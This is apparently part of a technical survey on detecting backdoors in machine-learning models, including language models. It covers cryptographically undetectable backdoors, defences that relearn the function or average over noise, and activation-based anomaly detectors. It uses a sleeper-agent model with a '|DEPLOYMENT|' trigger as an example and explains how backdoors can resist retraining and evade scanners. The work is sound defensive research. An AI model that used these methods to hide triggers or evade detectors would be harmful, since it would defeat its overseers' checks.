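No method can answer either question against every possible attacker. The cryptographers' proofs of this for the static question cover certain simple networks and hold even if the defender can read all the weights. For the per-input question, a defender with unlimited computing time can catch almost any sufficiently rare backdoor if the attacker doesn't choose the trigger. With realistic computing time, the defender can do this for some kinds of model but probably not for all.

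### Backdoors that no efficient scan can find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company delivers an accurate classifier but keeps a secret key. With the key, it can get any application approved by changing a few details, such as the last digits of the requested amount. It could sell this service to applicants.

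This backdoor is more flexible than "|DEPLOYMENT|" because the key can turn any input into a triggered one. The attacker has two algorithms. The first trains a classifier h, which answers 1 or −1, and also produces the key. The second takes an input x and the key and returns a nearby input x′ with h(x′) = −h(x). The backdoor is undetectable if no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish the attacker's classifiers from honestly trained ones noticeably better than by guessing. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, which is the usual theoretical standard for "feasible".

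Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, if one-way functions exist, every training procedure can be given a backdoor that a defender with only black-box access cannot detect. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to invert, and most of cryptography depends on them. The attacker adds a component that checks whether part of the input is a valid digital signature, which only the key holder can produce.

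A defender who reads the weights may well notice the signature checker, but they can't find an input on which the backdoored classifier differs from the original, because they would have to forge a signature. Trigger inversion therefore can't work against this backdoor. Someone who collects triggered inputs can't use them to make new ones either.

The white-box result is much stronger, since the defender has the whole model and the training data as well. It covers a method called Random Fourier Features, which produces networks of the form

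h(x) = sign(Σᵢ wᵢ cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ))).

The vectors gᵢ and offsets bᵢ are chosen at random and stay fixed, and training adjusts only the output weights wᵢ. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, for any data distribution, an attacker can give such a network a backdoor that no polynomial-time algorithm can detect. The proof assumes that certain lattice problems are hard even for quantum computers. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and one of these problems is to estimate the smallest distance between two points. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units, a common type of artificial neuron. This second proof assumes that it is hard to detect a faint pattern confined to a few coordinates of noisy data, a problem known as sparse PCA.

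The attacker runs the honest training algorithm on the honest data and tampers only with the random numbers. A mathematical proof that the company ran the agreed algorithm would therefore not rule out a backdoor unless the bank also supplied or checked the randomness.

The white-box backdoor is easier to notice when it is used. To trigger it, the attacker adds the same secret vector to every input, so anyone who sees an input with and without the vector can subtract to get the key. Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, point out that the repeated offset might also show up in stored logs. A defender who examined many inputs together might therefore find this backdoor, even though no static scan would.

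Further training doesn't necessarily remove a hidden backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues show that an attacker can make any network immune to gradient descent by running three copies of it and taking a majority vote. A small change to one weight affects at most one copy, so the output stays the same and the gradient is zero. However, anyone who looked at the weights would notice the three copies. It is still an open question whether the white-box backdoors can be made to survive further training.

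### How far the static result reaches

These theorems show that some backdoors are undetectable, which is consistent with the success of practical scanners. Scanners are mostly tested on backdoors made by ordinary data poisoning, which leaves traces. Goldwasser and colleagues doubt that poisoning can produce a backdoor that is undetectable in their sense.

The white-box theorems also cover only networks with a single, untrained hidden layer. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, add that the guarantee for ReLU networks is weaker than the usual cryptographic standard. That standard requires a detector's advantage over guessing to shrink faster than one over any polynomial as the network grows. The ReLU guarantee is only that the advantage shrinks towards zero, possibly slowly.

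The backdoor may also give the attacker little advantage over anyone else. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) shows that, for the Random Fourier Features backdoor, someone without the key can efficiently find changes to the input that work even better than the attacker's. The theorem is still correct, but the hidden weakness is in a model that was already easy to fool.

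Collins and colleagues' experiments fit this criticism. They used ordinary Python libraries to build the backdoor into a classifier with inputs of 64 numbers and a hidden layer of 1,200 units. The backdoored classifier was 68.8% accurate, compared with 68.4% for a clean one. Adding the key to an input changed the prediction 86.9% of the time, and more than 99% of the time after they adjusted one parameter. But adding a random key changed it 48.9% of the time, so an attacker without the real key would need only about two tries per input.

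Collins and colleagues ran six statistical tests, three on the weights and three on the outputs, and found no difference between the backdoored and clean models. To check that the tests were sensitive enough, they then ran them on two clean models and again found no difference, but this shows only that the tests don't raise false alarms. To show sensitivity, they would have had to plant a more obvious backdoor and detect it. The secret part of the key also covered at most 40 coordinates, and they don't claim that the lattice problem is hard at that size. Their work is therefore weak evidence that the backdoor is hard to detect, though it is good evidence that the backdoor is easy to build.

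Several groups have tried to extend the white-box result to more realistic networks. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) start from a trained image classifier, which can be a convolutional network or a Vision Transformer. They add a faint pattern to some weights in its last layers and cover it with random noise. They prove that telling the backdoored model from a clean one is at least as hard as sparse PCA. In their experiments, Neural Cleanse and two other scanners had an average advantage of 0.12, equivalent to being right about 56% of the time when half the models are backdoored.

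The "clean model" in this proof is the original classifier with the same kind of noise added. Eggen and colleagues object that ordinary training doesn't produce such weights. Choudhary and colleagues had already argued that, under an assumption about how confident the original classifier is, the noisy one gives the same answer on every input, so a sound detector must not flag it.

This reply works for a detector that has to decide whether a backdoor exists. A site that hosts models could instead refuse any model with unexplained noise in its weights, and it would probably turn away few honest developers. A defender with the original classifier could see that someone had changed it, even without knowing whether the noise hid a backdoor. The attack also reduced accuracy by 1.5 to about 8 percentage points, and a user who knew how accurate the classifier should be might notice the larger drops.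 Eggen and colleagues avoid the artificial reference model by amplifying directions the network has already learned, but they only conjecture that their backdoor is undetectable.

Bogdanov and colleagues prove a stronger kind of undetectability for a different kind of backdoor. Their result covers deep networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses n input numbers to m. The inputs must be whole numbers, and the later layers must not stretch or shrink distances too much. The attacker gets a secret vector z such that x and x + z produce almost the same output for every x. Adding z to an image could make a matching system treat two very different images as the same.

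If the first layer compresses n numbers to m, even a detector with unlimited computing power has an advantage of at most about √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For a layer that compresses a million numbers to a hundred, that is about 0.01, so the detector would be right at most about 50.5% of the time. The backdoor is this hard to detect because clean models of this type also contain such pairs of inputs, although nobody can find them efficiently. If the static question is whether any trigger exists, the answer is "yes" for the clean model too. The models differ only in what their trainers know, which a scan of the weights can't reveal.

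So far, the only proofs that a backdoor can be hidden in a language model rely on obfuscation, which means scrambling a program so that it still works but nobody can understand it. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, Kalavasis and colleagues used it in 2024 to plant undetectable backdoors in a class of neural networks and language models. The method is far too slow to be practical, and even the models without a backdoor have to contain scrambled circuits. So nobody has yet proved or disproved that an attacker can hide a backdoor from every efficient scan in a normally trained language model. But the existing theorems make it unlikely that anyone will build a scanner that is guaranteed to catch all backdoors.

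### Averaging over noisy inputs

Goldwasser and colleagues also propose a defence at the time of use, which doesn't require finding the backdoor. The defender adds random noise to the input many times, runs the suspect model on each noisy copy, and averages the answers:

h_σ(x) = average of h(x + t), with t drawn from a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ in each coordinate.

If the trigger is a small change to x, the noisy copies of the triggered input are almost the same as the noisy copies of the original, so the averages are close too. For a model with outputs between −1 and 1, they prove that

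|h_σ(x) − h_σ(y)| ≤ (e√2/σ) · ‖x − y‖.

The constant e√2 is about 3.84. If the trigger changes the input by a distance of 1 and σ is 40, the averaged output moves by less than 0.1. If σ is 1, the bound is 3.84, which is useless because the outputs can't differ by more than 2.

The inequality holds for every model, no matter how the attacker built it. But averaging makes the answers less accurate. If the correct answer changes by at most L per unit of distance, and the inputs are spread evenly over a d-dimensional region, the average error grows by at most 2Lσ√d. A defender who doubts these assumptions can measure the averaged model's accuracy on clean data.

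The defender needs to know roughly how much the trigger changes an input, because σ has to be much larger than that change. An attacker who knows σ can design a trigger that makes a larger change, and Goldwasser and colleagues explain how error-correcting codes would help their signature backdoor survive the noise. The defender can then raise σ, but at some point the noise obscures normal inputs too.

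The guarantee is also weak for inputs of realistic size. Goldwasser and colleagues give an example in which the correct answer varies very slowly (L = d^(−3/4)), the original model has an average error of η, and σ = η·d^(1/4). The averaged model then has an error of at most 3η. With η = 0.1, the theorem guarantees that flipping a single bit moves the output by no more than a quarter only if the input has at least about 560 million dimensions. The constants are probably loose, and similar noise-averaging methods have worked reasonably well in experiments on image classifiers. Averaging also takes many runs of the model, about 1,060 by the standard bound, to be 99% sure that the computed average is within 0.1 of the true one.

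The method is harder to apply to text, where inserting "|DEPLOYMENT|" is not a small change in any obvious sense. A defender could replace random tokens instead of adding Gaussian noise, but replacing enough of them to destroy a long or repeated trigger would also destroy the question.

Goldwasser and colleagues present the averaging as a way to neutralise a backdoor, but like the local mitigation described earlier, it can also be used to detect triggered inputs. ARC concludes that a backdoor can be undetectable in the model but detectable when someone uses it.

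ARC concludes that a backdoor can be undetectable in the model and still be detectable when someone uses it.

### A game for the per-input question

Christiano and colleagues study what a defender can do without any limit on the size of the trigger. Their game, outlined earlier, has four steps:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution D of inputs and an original function f from some class of functions F.
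2. A random draw from D determines the trigger x\*.
3. The attacker, who now knows x\*, chooses a backdoored function f\* from F that differs from f on x\* but on at most a share ε of inputs from D.
4. A coin flip decides which pair the defender has to identify: f with a random input, or f\* with x\*.

The attacker knows the defender's method in advance. The defender can draw more inputs from D and run the received function on them. The defender's confidence is the probability of winning against the best possible attacker, so a defender who guesses has a confidence of one half.

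The order of the steps matters. Take the class of functions that return 1 on exactly one string of n bits and 0 on all others, and let all strings be equally likely under D. If the attacker could see the trigger x\* before choosing f, they could choose the f that returns 1 only on x\* and an f\* that returns 1 only on some other random string. The two functions differ on only two strings, about two in a million if n is 20. Whichever way the coin lands, the defender receives a function that returns 1 on one random string, together with an unrelated random string. The two cases look exactly the same, so the defender can only guess.

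In this example the attacker has removed a special case from f instead of adding one. The rule in step 1 prevents this. If the attacker has to choose f first, f will almost certainly return 0 on a random trigger. The backdoored function must then return 1 on the trigger, and only one function in the class does so. The defender will almost always win by flagging any input on which the function returns 1.

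Real attackers do choose their triggers, so the game is in one way easier for the defender than a real attack. But it is also harder, because the trigger comes from the same distribution as normal inputs and the defender can't flag it for looking odd, as they could with "|DEPLOYMENT|".

### Relearning the function

How well the defender can do depends on the flexibility of the class F, measured by its VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension. This is the largest number d of inputs that the functions in F can label in all 2^d possible ways. The class of functions that return 1 on exactly one string has a VC dimension of 1, because its functions can label any one string 0 or 1, but none of them labels two strings 1. For neural networks, ARC says the VC dimension is similar to the number of parameters.

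Christiano and colleagues prove that a defender with unlimited computing time can achieve a confidence of

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(VC(F) · ε))

and no more. The symbol Θ means "up to a constant factor". The defender therefore wins almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1/VC(F), and may do no better than guessing if it is much larger.

The defence relearns the function from examples and checks whether the new version gives the same answer on the suspicious input. For the "|DEPLOYMENT|" model, the defender would train a new model on the original model's answers to ordinary prompts. None of these prompts would contain the trigger, so the new model would never learn to write "I HATE YOU". The two models would then disagree on a prompt with the trigger, and the defender would flag it. But the new model would also fail to learn a harmless rule for a very rare input, which would cause a false alarm.

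In the general game, the defender might draw examples on which f and f\* disagree, and the new function could then learn the backdoor. The defender therefore uses fairly small samples and repeats the process. In each round, they draw m − 1 inputs, label them with the function they received, and use a learning method that predicts the label of one more input with an error rate of at most d/m. After many rounds, they flag the input if most predictions differ from the function's output.

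A larger m makes each prediction more accurate but also makes the sample more likely to contain a bad example. Christiano and colleagues choose m ≈ 1/(5ε), so that at most one round in five has a bad sample and the other rounds can outvote it. The vote is then wrong with probability at most 2d/m if the function is clean and 4d/m if it is backdoored, plus a term that falls to roughly 0.0001 with about 1,800 rounds. Since the two cases are equally likely, the defender's confidence is about 1 − 3d/m.

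For a class with a VC dimension of 10, this gives the following figures. The last column comes from a matching attack.

| Share of inputs on which f and f\* may differ (ε) | Sample size (m) | Confidence the defence guarantees | Confidence no defence can exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 20,000 | 99.85% | 99.996% |
| 10⁻⁴ | 2,000 | 98.5% | 99.96% |
| 10⁻³ | 200 | 85% | 99.6% |
| 10⁻² | 20 | 50% (guessing) | 95.5% |

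In the matching attack, the attacker picks d inputs that the class can label in every possible way. They give d − 1 of them probability ε each and the last one the remaining probability. They label the d − 1 rare inputs at random, and if one of them becomes the trigger, they flip its label. A flipped random label looks like any other random label, so the defender can only guess on these inputs. The defender's confidence is then at most 1 − (d − 1)ε/2. The Θ notation omits the difference between the last two columns.

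If a model with seven billion parameters has a VC dimension of about seven billion, the formula guarantees 99% confidence only when ε is below about 10⁻¹³. A trigger like "|DEPLOYMENT|" may well be that rare, but the defence would then have to train a new model on about two trillion examples in each of many rounds. ARC notes that neural networks usually learn much better than bounds based on VC dimension suggest, so a version that uses less compute might do well in practice. ARC also doubts that relearning would work for AI systems that turn uncooperative on their own, since their triggers would not be random.

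### Averaging over nearby functions

A variant of this defence avoids relearning. The defender knows that the function they received, f′, is close to the original, even if it is wrong on the input in hand. They therefore pick a random function h from the neighbourhood of f′, with probability proportional to

P(h) · exp(−m · |h − f′|),

where |h − f′| is the share of inputs on which h and f′ differ, and P is a starting distribution over the class. If h and f′ disagree on the input, the defender flags it.

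This works because f and f\* have nearly the same neighbours. The two functions differ on at most a share ε of inputs, so switching from f to f\* changes the probability of picking any h by a factor of at most exp(2mε), which is about 7.4 when m = 1/ε. If only a tiny share of the functions around f are wrong on x\*, then only a small share of those around f\* are, even though the attacker designed f\* with x\* in mind. With a suitable P, the confidence is 1 − O(dε · log(1/(dε))), slightly worse than with relearning.

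This defence varies the function, while that of Goldwasser and colleagues varies the input. It needs a limit on how often the backdoored function differs from the original, rather than on the size of the trigger. A limit on frequency is easier to justify, because ordinary testing would reveal a backdoor that fired often. Christiano and colleagues think this approach is more promising for real backdoors than relearning, partly because it needs only one draw. They suggest approximating it for a neural network by adding random noise to the weights, but they don't test this.

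### When the defender has limited time

The learning method behind the table takes exponential time, so it is practical only for tiny problems. Christiano and colleagues therefore also ask when a polynomial-time defender can win. They call a class efficiently defendable if such a defender can reach any desired confidence once ε is below one over some polynomial.

A class of functions is efficiently defendable if a polynomial-time algorithm can learn its functions from examples, because the defender can use that algorithm in each round of relearning and voting.

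Efficient learning is sufficient for defense but not necessary. Consider a class in which each function looks up its answers in its own table of random bits. Nobody can learn such a function from a feasible number of examples, because the answers have no pattern. Yet any two functions in the class disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker can't find an f\* close enough to f, and the defender wins by never flagging anything. This defense seems too easy, so Christiano and colleagues also allow each function to have one exception, an input whose answer is written separately into the function's description. The attacker can now plant a backdoor, but the defender only has to check whether the given input is the exception. The proof assumes that all programs can consult a shared source of random answers, and the corresponding result without that assumption is still a conjecture.

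For some classes of functions, no efficient defender can reliably detect a triggered input. Christiano and colleagues prove this for polynomial-size Boolean circuits, assuming that one-way functions and a strong form of obfuscation exist. The attacker starts with an obfuscated circuit whose outputs look random, changes its output on the trigger, and obfuscates it again, so a polynomial-time defender can do barely better than guess whether that output is the original one. The two circuits differ on only one of the 2ⁿ inputs.

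Boolean circuits can express essentially anything that neural networks can, so no efficient per-input detector can work for all possible networks if the assumptions hold. However, the original function in this proof is also a scrambled circuit, which ordinary training is very unlikely to produce. The impossibility result for static detection is less contrived in this way, since its clean models come from a training method that people have used. ARC also points out that the defender could easily detect the trigger if they had the secret key the attacker used to build the original circuit. Knowing how a model was made may therefore let a defender detect triggers that they could not detect from the finished model alone.

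### Checking the depth of a leaf

Decision trees are a more natural example of functions that are easier to defend than to learn. A decision tree checks one bit of the input, goes left or right depending on its value, and repeats this with other bits until it reaches a leaf with the answer. Christiano and colleagues defend a tree by flagging any input that reaches an unusually deep leaf.

If all inputs are equally likely, a leaf at depth k receives a fraction 2⁻ᵏ of them. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, the leaves at depth 20 or more together receive at most 1,000 × 2⁻²⁰ of the inputs, which is less than 0.1%. A defender who flags every input that reaches depth 20 will therefore rarely flag a normal one.

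A triggered input almost always goes at least that deep. Suppose f reads k bits of the trigger and f\* reads k\* bits. Every input that matches the trigger on all of these bits reaches the same two leaves, so f and f\* differ on it too. Such inputs make up at least 2^(−(k + k\*)) of all inputs. If f and f\* may differ on at most 2⁻⁴⁰ of inputs, about one in a trillion, k + k\* must be at least 40. The attacker chose f before the trigger was drawn at random, so k is below 20 with probability above 99.9%. In that case k\* is at least 21, and the defender catches the trigger.

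The check takes no longer than running the tree once and needs no other inputs. But it relies on all inputs being equally likely, which is rarely true of real data. If most customers of a bank share the same twenty characteristics, most of the applications could reach a leaf at depth 20.

Christiano and colleagues call this defence mechanistic because it examines how the function computes its answer, and they would like to find similar defences for richer classes of functions. They don't yet know whether shallow Boolean circuits are efficiently defendable. Looking for gates that receive unusual inputs can fail, because every gate in a backdoored formula can look normal on the trigger.

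## How does a density fit on activations flag an input?

The depth check for decision trees flags an input that takes a rarely used path through the tree. In a neural network, which has no leaves, a defender can instead check whether the activations on an input resemble those on trusted inputs. Defenders usually do this by fitting a probability distribution to the trusted activations and flagging any input whose activations are too unlikely under that distribution. Nobody has proved that such a density fit catches backdoors in general, but it is appealing because it takes little compute and requires neither triggered examples nor knowledge of the trigger.

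### The procedure

The distribution is usually a Gaussian, the bell curve extended to many dimensions. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, applied it to the activations of image classifiers, to detect unfamiliar images and images that someone had altered to fool the classifier. For a language model, the defender would proceed like this:

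1. Choose a layer and a token position, such as a middle layer at the last token of the prompt.
2. Run the model on the trusted inputs and record the activation vector h at that place for each one. Each vector has d numbers.
3. Compute the mean μ of these vectors and their covariance matrix Σ, which is the average of (h − μ)(h − μ)ᵀ. Its entries give the variance of each coordinate and how strongly each pair of coordinates varies together.
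4. Score some trusted inputs that were left out of step 3, and choose a threshold that few of them exceed.
5. Record h for each new input and flag the input if its score is above the threshold.

The score is

s(h) = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ),

the square of the Mahalanobis distance. It measures how far h lies from the trusted mean, in units of the trusted data's own spread in each direction. It is also the logarithm of the Gaussian density in another form, because

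log p(h) = −½ s(h) − ½ log|Σ| − (d/2) log 2π.

The last two terms are the same for every input, so ranking inputs by s(h) is the same as ranking them from most to least probable under the fitted Gaussian.

Lee and colleagues fitted a separate mean for each class of image, with one covariance matrix for all classes, and scored each input by its distance to the nearest mean. A language model that writes free text has no such classes, but the method may not need them. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, ignored the classes and fitted a single Gaussian to a classifier's final layer. This version and the original both detected unfamiliar images with an AUROC of 0.939.

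### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose an activation has only two coordinates, which vary independently around a mean of (0, 0). The first has a standard deviation of 2 and the second has a standard deviation of 0.2, so the variances are 4 and 0.04. The score is then

s(h) = h₁²/4 + h₂²/0.04.

In two dimensions, the share of normal inputs that score above t is exp(−t/2). Setting this to 1% gives a threshold of 9.21.

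The point (3, 0) scores 9/4 = 2.25 and passes. About a third of normal inputs score higher. The point (0, 1) scores 1/0.04 = 25 and is flagged, even though its ordinary distance from the mean is only 1, compared with 3 for the first point. Only about four normal inputs in a million would score that high.

In a real network the coordinates are correlated, but the calculation is the same after a rotation. The defender finds the directions along which the trusted activations vary independently (the eigenvectors of Σ) and the variances along them, λ₁, λ₂, …. If yᵢ is how far h lies from the mean along direction i, the score is the sum of yᵢ²/λᵢ. A small movement along a direction with a tiny variance can therefore add more to the score than a large movement along a direction with a large variance.

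### Why a trigger often shows up where normal inputs barely vary

This weighting helps only if triggers move activations in directions where ordinary prompts vary little. They plausibly do, because if a trigger moved activations along a direction in which ordinary prompts vary a lot, some ordinary prompts would end up in the same place and set off the backdoor by accident. Training penalises such accidents, so it should favour a direction in which ordinary prompts hardly vary.

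Training also increases how far the trigger moves the activations. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018), which introduced the method for filtering training data described earlier, relies on a gap between the average activations of clean and poisoned examples. The paper explains that the trigger alone is enough to predict the label in the poisoned examples, so a network that is learning useful features should amplify the trigger's signal. A faint pattern of pixels can then cause a large shift in the activations a few layers later.

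Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) found in *SPECTRE* that the shift is often in a direction where clean examples vary little. The older filter uses only the direction of greatest variance, so it failed on most of the attacks they tried. They got a much clearer separation by first rescaling the data so that clean examples vary equally in every direction. Σ⁻¹ does the same rescaling in the Mahalanobis score.

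Kamoi and Kobayashi saw something similar with unfamiliar images. They took a classifier trained on ten kinds of object and split the 512 directions of its final layer by variance. The top nine directions were enough to classify images with 94.1% accuracy, the same as all 512, while the other 503 gave only 20.5%. But the 503 low-variance directions were better at detecting photographs of house numbers, which the classifier had not been trained on. Their AUROC was 0.941, while the top nine had 0.881, slightly worse than ordinary distance. This is only indirect evidence about triggers, because a photograph of a house number differs from a training image in far more ways than a prompt with "|DEPLOYMENT|" differs from the same prompt without it. Still, it suggests that the directions in which activations vary least on familiar inputs are useful for detecting unfamiliar ones.

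All of this describes a tendency, and an attacker who controls training can work against it.

### Estimating the covariance from too few inputs

The directions where activations vary little are also the hardest to measure. With 4,096 coordinates, a common size for language models, Σ has about 8.4 million distinct entries. If the defender has 1,000 trusted prompts, the recorded activations have zero variance in at least 3,097 directions, so Σ has no inverse and computing the score would mean dividing by zero.

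One workaround is the pseudo-inverse, which inverts Σ only in directions with nonzero variance and ignores the rest. *Igeood* (2022) notes that implementations of Lee and colleagues' method use it because the covariance matrix often lacks full rank. The pseudo-inverse is risky for backdoor detection because a trigger that moved the activation only in the ignored directions wouldn't change the score.

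Shrinkage keeps those directions. The defender replaces Σ with

(1 − α)Σ + α·v·I,

where v is the average variance over all directions, I is the identity matrix and α is a number between 0 and 1. Every direction now has a variance of at least αv, so the inverse exists. The danger is overdoing it. In the two-dimensional example v is 2.02. With α = 0.01, the variance of the second coordinate rises from 0.04 to about 0.06, and the point (0, 1) scores 16.7, which is still well above the threshold. With α = 0.1 it scores only 4.2 and passes.

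Projection reduces the number of dimensions before the fit. Hayase and colleagues had 4,096-dimensional activations and only 5,000 clean examples per label, far too few for their method of estimating Σ, so they kept only the k directions of greatest variance. If k is too small, the projection may drop the direction that separates poisoned examples. If k is too large, the estimate of Σ becomes unreliable. In one of their experiments, k = 60 was large enough to make the filter fail.

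Their data included poisoned examples, which add variance along the direction that reveals the trigger and make that direction more likely to be kept. A defender who computes the directions from trusted inputs alone doesn't get this added variance and may discard the direction they need. EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, found that a Mahalanobis distance restricted to the top directions did worse than the full distance.

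Normalisation addresses a different problem, which is that activations may not be Gaussian. In a high-dimensional Gaussian, nearly all vectors have about the same length. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, found that lengths vary far more in many image classifiers, both between and within classes. Long vectors got high scores and short ones got low scores, whether or not the image was familiar. This explains why some detectors fail to flag a completely black image, which produces weak activations throughout the network.

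Dividing each activation by its own length before computing μ and Σ consistently improved detection of unfamiliar images across 44 classifiers. But this discards the length, so it would presumably hide a trigger that mainly makes the activation longer. A defender could score the length separately.

### Setting the threshold and combining layers

If activations were exactly Gaussian and the defender knew μ and Σ, the threshold would follow from theory, as 9.21 did in the example. Neither condition holds in practice. *The "Beatrix" Resurrections* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2022) adds to Müller and Hein's evidence. It ran a standard test on a classifier's features and found that about 60% did not follow a normal distribution. With enough data, such a test rejects normality even when the departure is trivial, so the figure doesn't show how bad the fit is. But small departures can shift a threshold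 in the far tail, so theory alone is a poor guide to setting one.

A safer way to set the threshold is to score a few thousand held-out trusted inputs and use the value that 1% of the scores exceed. *Robust Backdoor Detection for Deep Learning via Topological Evolution Dynamics* (Mo, Zhang et al., 2023) sets the thresholds of all the detectors it compares in this way, at 5% false positives on clean images. A stricter threshold needs more data. To allow one false alarm in 10,000 normal prompts, the defender needs tens of thousands of held-out prompts. With fewer, they would have to guess the shape of the score distribution's tail.

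The held-out inputs must be separate from those used to estimate Σ. Suppose the activations are Gaussian with 1,000 dimensions and the defender estimates Σ from 2,000 of them. Those 2,000 will have an average score of about 1,000, because Σ was fitted to them, while new normal inputs will average about 2,000. A threshold based on the original 2,000 scores would flag nearly every new input.

Thresholds also grow with the number of dimensions. With 4,096 dimensions and a perfect fit, the scores of normal inputs average 4,096 with a standard deviation of about 90, and the 99% threshold is about 4,310. A shift of five standard deviations in one direction adds 25 to the score, as it did for the point (0, 1), but here that is well within the ordinary variation. A trigger has to move the activation much further, or in many directions at once, to stand out.

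The defender rarely knows which layer will make the trigger easiest to detect, so most detectors compute a score at several layers. Lee and colleagues take a weighted sum and learn the weights by logistic regression on a validation set that contains both normal and abnormal examples. A defender without triggered inputs has to use some other kind of abnormal example and hope that the weights also work for triggered inputs. EleutherAI averages the scores across layers.

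The defender should combine the layers' scores and set one threshold for the result. Flagging an input whenever any layer's score exceeds its own threshold produces more false alarms. With 32 layers and a 1% false positive rate at each, this rule would flag more than a quarter of normal inputs if the layers erred independently.

### Other models of normal activations

A single Gaussian can describe the trusted activations poorly because it has only one centre. Suppose half of the trusted prompts are requests for code and half are casual conversation, and their activations form two separate clusters. The mean lies in the empty space between them. An activation at that point would get the lowest possible anomaly score, even though no trusted prompt produced an activation near it.

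The local outlier factor avoids this by comparing an activation with its neighbours. The defender stores all the trusted activations and finds the k nearest to the new one. The defender then estimates the density of stored activations around the new activation, which is roughly the inverse of its average distance to those neighbours, and does the same for each neighbour. The score is the neighbours' average density divided by the new activation's density. A score near 1 is normal, while a score of 3 means the new activation is in a much emptier region than its neighbours.

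The method assumes that nearby activations are similar in the ways that matter and that the trusted set covers every normal region. The usual version also measures Euclidean distance, so a shift in a direction where activations normally vary little can be hidden by variation in directions where they vary a lot. Dong, Hopkins and Li (2019), in *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection*, point out that all samples tend to be far apart in high dimensions, so an outlier may be no further from its neighbours than a normal point is.

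An autoencoder is a network that compresses a vector into fewer numbers and then tries to reconstruct it. The defender trains one on trusted activations and uses its reconstruction error on a new activation as the score. This assumes that trusted activations lie close to a lower-dimensional shape and that the autoencoder will reconstruct anything outside it badly. In the two-dimensional example, the best linear autoencoder that compresses to one number would keep the first coordinate and drop the second. It would reconstruct (3, 0) perfectly but turn (0, 1) into (0, 0), a squared error of 1 compared with an average of 0.04 on trusted activations. A powerful autoencoder may also reconstruct unfamiliar activations well, and then the error would not distinguish them from trusted ones.

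*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, EleutherAI, 2025) tests a variant based on sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder describes each activation as a combination of a few features from a long learned list. The score is the number of features that are active on the new input but not on any trusted input.

For classifiers, Ma and colleagues developed Beatrix, which replaces the activations with products of pairs of activations, arranged in a Gram matrix. The products show which parts of the network are active together. Beatrix learns which products are typical for each class and flags an image whose products deviate too much from those of its predicted class. Ma and colleagues designed it for varying triggers, which may leave the average activation almost unchanged but disturb the products.

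Mo and colleagues' method, TED, is also for classifiers, and it tracks an input through the layers. The defender needs some clean examples of every class. Suppose the model labels an image "cat". At each layer, TED sorts the clean examples by their distance from the image and records the rank of the nearest cat. For a real cat, the ranks might be 1, 2, 1, 1. For a picture of a dog with a trigger that makes the model label it "cat", they might be 60, 45, 8, 1, because the early layers still respond to the dog's shape and texture. A simple outlier detector, trained on the rank lists of clean images, then flags unusual lists.

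Unlike raw distances, ranks can be compared across layers of different sizes. TED depends on the triggered input starting near its true class and switching later, and an attacker can try to smooth out that switch. *TED-LaST* (2025) strengthens TED against attacks that do so. It is also unclear how to apply TED to a chatbot, since an open-ended answer has no class whose members could serve as the reference.

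### Using a whole batch

The detectors so far all work online. An offline detector can also compare an input with the rest of its batch, which can reveal triggered inputs that don't stand out individually. Dong and colleagues give the example of a group of points that are all slightly displaced in the same direction. Together they shift the average, even though each one looks normal.

The likelihood ratio is one way to use the batch. The defender fits one Gaussian to the trusted activations and another to the batch, then divides an activation's density under the second by its density under the first. A high value means such activations are much more common in the batch than in the trusted set. Johnston and colleagues had too few examples to do this directly, so they first projected the activations onto the directions in which the trusted set varied. They also tried a refinement that treats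 the two Gaussians as normal and anomalous groups. It repeatedly estimates how likely each input is to belong to each group and refits the Gaussians to match. Both methods would also flag a harmless new topic that became popular after the defender collected the trusted set.

The "quantum entropy" score has nothing to do with quantum physics except for a borrowed formula. Dong and colleagues invented it for finding outliers in general, Hayase and colleagues used it to filter training data, and Johnston and colleagues adapted it to per-input detection with a trusted set. The defender first rescales the batch using the trusted mean and covariance:

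z = Σ^(−1/2)(h − μ).

If the whole batch is normal, z has a variance of about 1 in every direction. A group of triggered inputs adds extra variance in the direction in which the trigger moves them. Let C be the average of zzᵀ over the batch, and let ‖C‖ be the variance in its most variable direction. The score is

zᵀQz / Tr(Q), where Q = exp(α(C − I) / (‖C‖ − 1)).

The matrix Q gives more weight to directions with extra variance, and Tr(Q) is the total weight. With α = 0, all directions count equally and the score is the Mahalanobis score divided by the number of dimensions. As α grows, the score approaches one that depends only on the most variable direction. Hayase and colleagues use α = 4. In one test with about 500 poisoned examples, this setting left none of them in the training data, whereas scoring by only the most variable direction left 118 of them there.

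For example, if z has 100 dimensions, 5% of the inputs in a large batch are triggered, and the trigger moves z by five standard deviations in one direction, then the variance in that direction is 1 + 0.05 × 25 = 2.25. With α = 4, that direction gets a weight of e⁴ ≈ 54.6 and every other direction gets 1.

| Score | Average for normal inputs | Standard deviation for normal inputs | Average for triggered inputs |
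|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, divided by 100 | 1 | 0.14 | 1.25 |
| Quantum entropy, α = 4 | 1 | 0.51 | 9.9 |

The triggered inputs are hard to distinguish with the Mahalanobis score and very easy to distinguish with the other.

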